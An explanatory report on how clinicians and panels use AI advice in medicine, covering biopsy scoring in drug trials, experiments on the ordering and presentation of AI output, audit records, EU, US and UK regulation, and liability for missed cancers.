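The program could bias a trial if a drug changes the look of liver tissue in a way that the program misreads. The scores of many treated patients would then be wrong in the same direction, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help. Independent readers offer some protection. If three readers each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a patient improved, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Rerunning a program that is right 80% of the time doesn't make it more accurate, and under the two-point rule its pathologist can't correct one-point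 errors.

EMA saw part of this problem and advises sponsors to check whether a drug's effect differs between slides that the program scored and rejected slides that people scored. But rejections are so rare that a trial with 1,000 biopsies might have only about 18 rejected scarring scores to compare. Having an independent panel score a random sample of all the slides would be a much stronger test.

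### When the scoring method decides the result

PathAI and drug companies have rescored several completed trials using the program without a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, the trial's main pathologist found that 56% of treated patients had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning, compared with 26% on placebo. The figures were 42% and 19% from a second pathologist's scores, and 41% and 19% from the program's. All three sets of scores showed a significant benefit, though the two pathologists' figures for the same treated patients differed by 14 percentage points.

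In a pegbelfermin trial, only the program's scores showed a significant benefit. In a semaglutide trial, its scores showed a clearer dose-response relationship but smaller effects at the lower doses. EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions.

The WAYFIND trial tested semaglutide with two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis. It missed its main goal, an improvement in scarring, when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* reports that the combination met the goal when pathologists used the AI program, and argues that the trial would have succeeded if its design had included the program.

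That may be right, since noisy scores can hide a real effect. But a biased scoring method could produce the same significant result, and the biopsies alone can't show which explanation is correct. The company making the argument also sells the program, and it made the argument after the original result was known. A sponsor who chooses the program before a trial begins avoids the suspicion of picking the more favourable scores, but still can't be sure that the program's scores are more accurate.

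Regulators can grant early approval based on biopsy results, but full approval requires evidence of patients' health over several years. In the meantime, a scoring error could put an ineffective drug on the market or keep a useful one from patients who have few other treatments.

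## Tested ways of ordering and presenting AI advice

In the liver trials, pathologists see the program's scores while they assess the slides, so nobody can tell how often they would have given the same scores without it. One remedy is to show people the AI output only after they have decided. Researchers have tested this and several other safeguards, though mostly on individual clinicians rather than panels.

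### Deciding before seeing the AI output

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities on X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion, which is a drawback if a service relies on readers to refer their own difficult cases.

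In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans. For each scan, the radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. On average, the AI disagreed with a radiologist's first diagnosis on about 23 scans, and the radiologist changed their answer on fewer than five of those (20%). The radiologists' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%.

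This is under-reliance, but it reduced accuracy only slightly. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 44% of the time, so the AI was right in the other 56% of disputes. Accepting its answer in every dispute would have gained them about two correct diagnoses in 75. Overruling a better program as often would reduce accuracy much more.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving physicians AI advice before and after they answered. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a chatbot based on GPT-4. One group saw the chatbot's analysis before answering, and the other answered first and could then revise. The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians scored without AI, but the difference between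 the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Deciding first therefore doesn't reliably improve decisions. It seems to weaken the influence of advice in general, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is good. The advice in this trial was good, as the chatbot alone averaged 87%. The lasting benefit of deciding first is a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI output.

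### Keeping the AI's answer independent

Physicians in the trial who answered before using the chatbot then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. Everett and colleagues checked 29 of its responses from each group. The chatbot's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. Much of its second opinion may therefore have repeated what the physician had already written.

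*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem in eight language models (21 versions), using case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A clinician's input could make the models' later advice better or worse. Programs that score only the image don't have this problem. A hospital that uses a chatbot could avoid it by running the chatbot on the case alone and saving the answer before anyone enters an opinion.

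### A tumour board that reconsidered its decisions

*A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which a real panel decided before seeing the AI's advice. The panel was the tumour board at Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bangalore, a group of specialists who meet to choose treatment for cancer patients. Between 2016 and 2018, the board decided on treatment in 1,000 cases, then looked at the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology and the evidence behind them. It changed 136 of its decisions. The board said it made these changes because Watson had supplied recent evidence for newer treatments (55%), a better personalised alternative (30%) or new insights from patient data and clinical experience (15%).

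Somashekhar and colleagues, one of whom had retired from IBM Research, call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they don't report checking whether the new decisions were better. The board also had no comparison cases that it reconsidered without Watson, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering the cases rather than from Watson's advice.

The final decisions probably followed Watson quite closely. If the board changed its mind only where it had disagreed with Watson, the reported 92% agreement must describe the decisions after reconsideration, because 92% implies only about 80 disagreements and the board made 136 changes. On that assumption, the board first disagreed with Watson in about 216 cases and changed its decision in 63% of them, roughly three times the rate among the prostate radiologists. Evidently, a panel can still often defer to AI even when it decides first.

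The Hospitalist describes an earlier study at Manipal in which the board compared its past decisions for 638 breast cancer patients with Watson's recommendations, then reviewed the cases where they differed again without seeing what Watson had recommended. The blinding was a useful control because any decision the board changed would reflect newer knowledge or a second look rather than the software's influence.

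Most research on AI in cancer meetings measures how often programs agree with teams, ordinary practice or guidelines, rather than testing ways to order or present their advice. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of such agreement, which ranged from 23% to 99%. These figures don't show whether the programs influenced anyone. In one French study, the share of breast cancer decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4% after teams began using a program. This suggests software can change a panel's decisions, though the program's advice itself came from guidelines.

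### Why clinicians treat silence as advice

Another safeguard, called selective prediction, is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Simulations of it usually assume that clinicians who get no advice will decide as if there were no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease needs its own treatment.

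The clinicians treated three patients on paper without AI and then six with it. Three of the six cases involved predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only decisions about diseases for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

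| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments without advice as they did with wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

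After the three cases without AI, everyone in the second group had to confirm that the AI could withhold a prediction whether or not it suspected the disease. Many apparently still took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

Clinicians can often reasonably draw conclusions when a program gives no advice. Suppose a program gives no advice on 10% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of patients without it (invented figures). The lack of advice then cuts the odds of pneumonia to a third of what they were. It is neutral only if the program is equally likely to give no advice on sick and healthy patients. Similarly, a mammogram the program leaves unmarked is evidence that the woman is healthy, which helps explain why readers find it so reassuring when the program has missed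 a cancer.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of selective prediction, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real program wouldn't have the true diagnoses, so it would show some high-confidence predictions that were wrong. Experience with decision-support software may reduce the harm. The rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 among the others. But the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

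A consensus workflow can require more human review whenever the AI abstains, so that each reader doesn't have to decide what the abstention means. The Dutch hybrid-reading simulation did this by assigning mammograms to two radiologists when the AI was uncertain.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Software can also show its prediction with a warning about how far to trust it. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting, the radiologist Manisha Bahl presented a mammogram display with three zones: one for reliable positive predictions, one for reliable negative predictions, and one for cases where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 95% with the display (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ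 significantly.

This result needs caution, though a gain this large would make the display the most effective safeguard of all. Only 66.4% of the women whom unaided readers cleared were healthy. The other third had cancer, compared with about 2 in 1,000 in the English screening figures. The readers' overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases, measured across all operating points, also did not improve significantly. Either the study was too small to detect an improvement, or the display mainly made readers more willing to recall women. Bahl herself calls for larger studies.

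The message in the uncertain zone resembles the one that seems to have led clinicians to undertreat patients with respiratory failure. It may do less harm in mammography because the reader has one main question to answer and sees no predictions about other diseases. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, using a single-question conservation task, in which withholding predictions did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

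### Explanations and written reasons

The effect of explanations is hard to measure because they usually come with the advice. The chatbot in the trial by Everett and colleagues produced a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. An earlier trial, using the same cases and an ordinary chatbot, had found no significant benefit from AI. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but their participants were also more used to chatbots. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The new trial also had no group that used the chatbot without the critiques.

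Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of presentation in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans, sometimes unaided, sometimes with reference material from a knowledge base, and sometimes with a program that drew on the same knowledge base. The program listed the treatment options, the conditions each required, and what to do if those conditions weren't met. On a 100-point scale of how fully the plans met the clinical requirements, physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the reference material and 66.3 with the program.

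Organising the information therefore seems to have added about five points beyond the gain from supplying it. The scale measures what a plan covers, not what happens to the patient, and the physicians worked alone. Several authors work for the medical technology company Medlinker. Neither experiment shows whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

Some panels already record why they overrule AI, as the senior readers in Aberdeen did. Wu and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which cancer teams gave reasons for departing from a program's recommendation, such as other illnesses, unusual tumours or a place in a clinical trial. These reasons help anyone who later reviews the decision. But neither service compared its panels with panels that gave no reasons, so these records don't show whether requiring written reasons improves decisions.

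A rule that makes reviewers justify overruling the AI, but not accepting its advice, could make things worse because accepting is less work. Manipal's board had to explain only the decisions it changed, which made it easier to keep its original decision. Asking for a short reason either way would avoid favouring one choice.

### Accuracy feedback and planted errors

The second part of the prostate study tested feedback. At least 30 days after the first part, the same eight radiologists saw how accurate they had been alone and with AI, how accurate the AI had been, and how often changing their minds had helped or hurt. After answering a required question about these figures, they read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start.

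On the 50 scans that appeared in both parts, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% the first time and 64.7% after the feedback, while the AI alone scored 70%. Across all 100 scans, they still overruled the AI on about 22 and were right on only 35% of those. Radiologists can learn from this kind of feedback that the AI is more accurate overall, but not which of its answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the new order together, so one may have helped while the other hurt.

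Planted errors are a standard method in experiments on automation bias. A screening service could add old mammograms with known outcomes and wrong AI output to its reading lists to test directly whether its reviewers can recognise and reject bad advice. The experiments don't show whether regular planted errors would also keep reviewers alert, and too many might teach them to distrust an accurate program.

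### From individual readers to panels

None of the experiments on selective prediction, the three-zone display or accuracy feedback tested a panel that discussed its cases. Such tests may exist, since Wu and colleagues excluded studies solely about how AI influences behaviour.

The prostate study's majority vote of eight radiologists is a partial substitute, since a vote among eight people is quite different from a conversation between two or three. In the first part of the study, the vote was right on 73.3% of scans after the radiologists had seen the AI's answers, compared with 66.2% for the average radiologist and 69.3% for the AI. Combining opinions helped, although the lead over the AI was only three scans out of 75. In the second part, with the AI's answer visible from the start, the vote scored 75% and the AI 76%.

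### What an audit should record

With so little evidence from panels, a service that introduces AI has to find out for itself how its own panel responds. To do that, it needs these records for every case:

| Record | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each person's opinion before seeing the AI output or a colleague's view | Whether later agreement was independent |
| The AI output, including the software version and threshold | Whether the advice was right, and whether an update changed it |
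| The order in which each person saw the other opinions and the AI output, with times | Whether people really decided first |
| The final decision and who made it | Who changed their mind, and who overruled whom |
| The patient's outcome, including for patients the panel dismissed | Whether the changes were improvements |

The times matter because people don't always follow the planned order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to give the chatbot their own answers departed from the procedure in at least one case. Some pasted in only the case description.

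Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show why first opinions are worth recording. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without. In the AI session, the software saved each student's first answer, the AI output and the final answer. Judged by the labels in the public database that supplied the images, the students corrected 184 wrong answers after seeing the AI output but also changed 59 right answers to wrong ones. Comparing only the accuracy of the two sessions would have shown a gain of about five percentage points but not the 59 new errors.

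### Why the reference panel must not see the AI output

Auditors also need a way to decide which answers were right. Follow-up eventually shows this for many screening decisions, but for liver biopsies and early arthritis, expert opinion may be the best standard available. The same knee study shows how much an audit's result then depends on which experts are used.

The AI was trained on other images and labels from the same database, so Baltay and colleagues asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the 50 images again without seeing the labels, the AI output or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the images too uncertain to call healthy or diseased.

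| | Database labels, 50 images | Independent panel, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected after seeing AI output | 184 | 61 |
| Right answers abandoned after seeing AI output | 59 | 40 |

The benefit of AI was clear when students' answers were scored against the database labels (p = 0.002), but it was smaller and not significant in the main analysis using the panel's grades (p = 0.18). Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI moved students towards the database's label even though the experts could not settle on an answer. The benefit was also not significant when all 23 were counted as healthy or when all 23 were counted as diseased.

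The choice of reference also changed which students seemed to trust the AI too much. The panel found disease in five knees that the database labelled healthy. For those five images, 101 instances of agreeing with the AI changed from over-reliance to justified trust, and 51 changed the other way. A hospital that judged its staff by such records could easily blame the wrong people.

The study didn't include a reference panel that had seen the AI output, but such a panel would probably favour the AI. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gave an AI estimate nearly as much weight as their own. If reference experts did the same, they would adopt some of the AI's errors. Those errors would then count as correct answers in the audit, and readers who had rightly disagreed would be marked down.

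Keeping the experts blind to the AI output is practical even for complicated decisions. In the lung cancer study, Wang and colleagues had 20 chief physicians write the reference standards for 40 cases without seeing any plans from the program or the participants. But blinded experts can still be wrong. The three in the knee study agreed on the exact grade only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.18), so auditors should also keep each expert's individual opinion and report uncertain cases separately.

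## What regulators and professional bodies require of the human reviewer

Hospitals that adopt safeguards like these mostly do so by choice. Neither the European Union's main law on AI nor the US guidance on decision-support software requires readers to form an opinion before they see the AI's. Both apply mainly to software makers. They set out what a product must allow a clinician to do, and largely leave hospitals and professional bodies to make sure the clinician does it.

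### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that reads mammograms will normally be one, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do:

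- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The manufacturer must make all this possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", by building measures into the product or specifying ones for the hospital to take. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article puts a duty on the radiologist personally.

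On paper, these requirements come close to effective authority because they cover information, skill and power. They cover time only if "support" includes it. The Act is weakest on automation bias, since it requires only that people can remain aware of it. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions still misled trained physicians. The power to override also helps only if somebody doubts the output.

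Article 14 is less clear on whether a service could let software close low-scoring cases that nobody reads. It ties the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy and the context, so a hospital might argue that it oversees the program by tracking its results and checking a sample. But it also requires that people be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", which is hard to do for a mammogram that nobody has opened. The reading that rules out closing cases unread seems closer to the text. It would also cast doubt on using any rule like the two-point rule from the liver trials in patient care.

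Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An interval cancer can appear two or three years after the screen, so a hospital that kept the logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record of the AI output, which an audit would need, long before it learned of the cancer. The article also requires hospitals and other users to tell people that AI helped to make a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so this duty doesn't cover women screened with it.

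### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require people to check each result from one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

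The biometric check has nearly the opposite effect to medical double reading, although both use two people. It begins after the software has found a match, and both people must agree before anyone acts on it. Double reading covers every mammogram, including the normal ones, and one reader's suspicion is enough to keep the case open. If two readers with independent errors each flag 80% of cancers, they would catch 96% when either flag is enough for a recall but 64% when both must agree, leaving arbitration aside.

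The biometric rule makes sense where the main danger is acting on a false match. It doesn't help when the software fails to recognise somebody, the equivalent of a missed cancer. The two people also know the software's answer before they start, so they are less independent than two blinded readers. They are more like the Stockholm panel reviewing a case that only the AI had flagged.

Lawmakers wrote an explicit two-person requirement into Article 14 for biometrics but not for medical devices, so it would be hard to argue that the article implicitly requires a second human reader for mammograms.

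### August 2028, for new devices

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products in Annex I.

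Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so a hospital could buy an older system in 2029 and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline may cover many public screening programmes, depending on whether a public hospital counts as an authority.

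Software also changes much faster than an X-ray machine, as Vara's frequent updates during PRAIM showed. If an update significantly changed the design, the manufacturer would have to comply with all the high-risk rules. This could discourage manufacturers from making safety improvements that would count as significant design changes.

The Omnibus weakened a duty that already applies to hospitals. Until July 2026, they had to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

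Article 14 may also change before it takes effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and in those areas it may limit Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. It cannot lower the overall level of protection, and this power does not cover the hospital's duties in Article 26.

In a separate proposal that went further, the Commission suggested in December 2025 reforming device law so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, although it could bring some back later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Parliament and the member governments rejected that change when they negotiated the Omnibus in May 2026, and Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* concludes that it will not happen. The device-law reform itself is still pending. Parliament's health committee largely kept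 the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Until lawmakers finish, the 2028 date is somewhat provisional.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the first thing to settle is whether the software is a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and therefore from device regulation. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions that it interprets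 are law. Software is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
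4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what information the program needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. A clinician could then see, for example, that a recommendation followed from a particular guideline and that the program had no recent kidney test result.

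Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The National Law Review notes that the previous guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third condition. The new guidance also says that time pressure increases automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because no prompt appeared. The missed cancers in the eye-tracking experiment fit that description.

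Mammography software fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so explaining its scores more clearly to meet the fourth would make no difference. Software that only measures a nodule and programs that read pathology slides fail for the same reason. Congress drew this line by the type of data the software uses, not by how easily a clinician could check the result. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expects the 2026 guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

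FDA could still treat two programs used in the same consensus meeting differently. A program that outlines a suspicious spot is a device. But FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as it follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews and finalises the draft. The guidance also treats a summary of another program's output, such as the number of marks it made, as ordinary medical information. A chatbot could therefore give a panel an overall interpretation of the readers' reports and the AI marks without FDA having reviewed it, and that interpretation might influence the decision more than the marks themselves. Treatment software like Watson for Oncology is also closer to what the exemption covers than software that outlines suspicious spots.

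The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the software to allow and places no duty on clinicians. Nobody has to check that a clinician actually reviews the basis for a recommendation. The condition is used only to determine which products are exempt from device regulation. For image-reading software, FDA sets the conditions of use when it authorises each product.

Another US law, the Mammography Quality Standards Act, regulates the reader more directly. It requires a qualified physician to interpret the mammogram and be named in the report. To stay qualified, the physician must have read at least 960 examinations in the previous two years. That averages 480 a year, less than a tenth of the 5,000 a year that the NHS expects of its arbitrators.

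### Britain's screening rules and the doctor's own duty

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates image-reading software as a medical device, mainly under regulations from 2002. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of mistakes in use, but the regulations contain no list like the one in Article 14.

Screening authorities have more influence over who reads a mammogram. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, commissioned a review of AI in breast screening. The review, published in the *BMJ* in 2021, found the evidence too weak to justify introducing AI. The EDITH trial is meant to supply better evidence. Meanwhile, double reading remains mandatory in the NHS, and the NHS rules for arbitrators are more detailed than any in EU or US law.

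The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with the help of AI and expects them to work within their competence. A doctor who accepts a wrong AI result therefore can't pass professional responsibility to the program. Many mammogram readers in England are radiographers, who are regulated by the Health and Care Professions Council instead, so two people on the same panel may have different professional regulators.

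### What radiology societies have said

Radiology societies have generally wanted the final decision to stay with a radiologist. In a joint 2019 statement on the ethics of AI, European and North American societies said that radiologists would remain ultimately responsible for patient care. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA that it was too early for software to read images autonomously.

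The tone had changed a little by 2024, when societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on buying and monitoring AI tools. The advice also covered how to judge whether a tool was suitable for autonomous use. These statements are clearer about who is responsible than about how two radiologists and a program should reach a joint decision. Radiologists can be responsible for every result a service sends out even if they have looked at only some of the images, so holding them responsible doesn't by itself rule out the more automated designs.

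### A mammogram that closes on agreement

Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram without seeing the AI output and finds nothing suspicious. The AI has also classified the mammogram as normal. The service closes the case and sends the woman a letter without a second person looking at the images.

| | European Union, once the AI Act's duties apply | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
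| People who must read the images | No number in the Act | One qualified physician | Two, outside trials |
| What the rules require for use of the AI | People able to understand, question and override it | Conditions in the product's authorisation | Doctors responsible for their own decisions |
| Review by a panel | Not in the Act | No federal rule | Not when both readers call the images normal |
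| Seniority | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | 960 examinations in two years | Detailed rules for arbitrators, who would not see this case |
| Legal minimum time per case | None | None | None |

In the United States this is an ordinary case. The law requires only one radiologist, so the case could have closed without any AI. In England it would depart from the NHS guidance unless it happened in a trial such as EDITH. In the EU, the Act allows the arrangement, but the European Commission's non-binding screening recommendations suggest keeping two human readers.

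Article 14 also fits awkwardly with good workflow design in this case. Hiding the AI output protects the radiologist's independence, but a radiologist who never sees the output can't interpret, question or reverse it, and so can hardly oversee the program. The hospital would have to assign oversight to someone else, perhaps the head of the screening service, who would see overall results instead of individual mammograms. Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise this. The European Union's amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying both articles, which could usefully clarify who oversees a program when it and the reader agree.

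The rules largely omit panels for the same reason. The AI Act refers to "natural persons" but doesn't specify whether a panel should see the AI output before or after its discussion, or whose view prevails if its members disagree about a flag. Even the detailed British rules apply only once a case reaches arbitration, and this case never does.

The rules on review time are the weakest. FDA considers time pressure when a decision is medically urgent. A screening result can wait two weeks, so the pressure on a screening reader comes instead from the number of images on the list. Nothing in the AI Act or the FDA guidance would make the 16 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists typically spent on a "normal" examination too short, although a court might disagree after a missed cancer.

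## Who answers when the final decision is wrong

A court reviewing a missed cancer already knows where the cancer was. Suppose a woman of 57 has a screening mammogram and the first reader sees nothing suspicious. The AI program, acting as second reader, marks a small density in her left breast. A senior arbiter compares the spot with her previous mammogram, thinks it hasn't changed and overrules the program. The woman gets a normal result. A year later she finds a lump, and a biopsy shows cancer in the spot the program marked.

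To win a negligence claim, a patient has to show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below a reasonable standard and harmed her as a result. If that person was a hospital employee, the hospital normally has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, usually whether or not it was careless.

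### A correct flag overruled

English law doesn't treat a wrong decision as negligent in itself. Under two leading cases, Bolam (1957) and Bolitho (1997), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the doctor's actions as proper, provided that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, works out what this means for doctors who use AI.

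The first reader is liable only if a reasonably competent reader would have flagged the density. That is hard to judge fairly afterwards. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. The woman must also show that the first reader's miss made a difference. In ScreenTrustCAD, panels recalled 39% of women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, against 5% of those flagged by the AI alone. A human flag might therefore have changed the arbiter's mind, but an English claimant has to prove that it probably would have, and 39% falls short of that. (A visible cancer would presumably do better than this average, since most of those women were healthy.)

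The arbiter is the more obvious person to blame, because they saw the AI's box and dismissed it. But arbiters in the London study overruled about 2,400 AI flags, and 93 of those women had cancer, so most of the overruled flags were not missed cancers. Comparing a spot with earlier images is also ordinary and sensible practice. The arbiter's defence would be weaker if they had never opened the earlier mammogram or had not recorded why the spot seemed harmless.

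Berz argues that a doctor has no general duty to follow a program just because it is more accurate on average. A program that beats the average reader may not beat a particular arbiter. She would hold a doctor liable for rejecting its advice only if the program was lawfully in use, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A box marked on a mammogram without explanation might not meet the last condition. Even if all three conditions are met, a doctor may reject the advice for a good clinical reason.

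The hospital would pay for negligence by either employee, and it could also be at fault itself, for instance if it gave arbiters too little time or no access to earlier images. The manufacturer bears little responsibility if its program found the cancer. It bears more if the box was in the wrong place, as happened with many of the overruled flags in London, because the program would then have missed the tumour and the arbiter would have been right about the marked spot.

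The woman must also show that the delay harmed her, whoever she sues for negligence. If the tumour grew slowly, she might have needed the same treatment even if it had been found a year earlier.

### A miss that both readers follow

Suppose two people read the mammogram with the program's output on the screen. The program marks nothing, both readers call the images normal, and the case closes without an arbiter seeing it.

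Whether the readers were negligent may depend on whom the court compares them with. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, a typical reader working without the AI found most of the cancers it missed, but found fewer than half when working with it. The miss therefore looks careless compared with what competent readers do alone, but most competent readers using the same program would have made it too. According to Berz, relying on a program that NICE has endorsed normally counts as reasonable unless the doctor ignores conflicting evidence or uses the program outside its intended scope. A reader who knew that the woman had reported a lump would have little excuse for relying on the program.

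The hospital bears more responsibility here because it chose to show both readers the AI output, when it could have hidden the output from at least one of them. It could defend that choice by citing trials such as MASAI, in which AI-supported reading found more cancers overall.

If the program had replaced the second reader, the woman would have one fewer claim. A hospital is vicariously liable for a careless human reader, but software isn't an employee and can't be negligent. She would have to prove that the first reader or the hospital was at fault, or that the program was defective.

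Proving a defect is difficult because every program misses some cancers. If the manufacturer stated a sensitivity of 80%, the program can miss a cancer and still be working as described. The patient would need evidence of something worse, such as an update that made the program less accurate. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School expects patients to struggle to get information about how a program works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, and to prove that the AI caused the outcome.

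### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will reduce some of these obstacles for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly counts software as a product.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also has to presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove and she has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

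A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Those rules could include the AI Act's human oversight requirements once they apply to medical devices.

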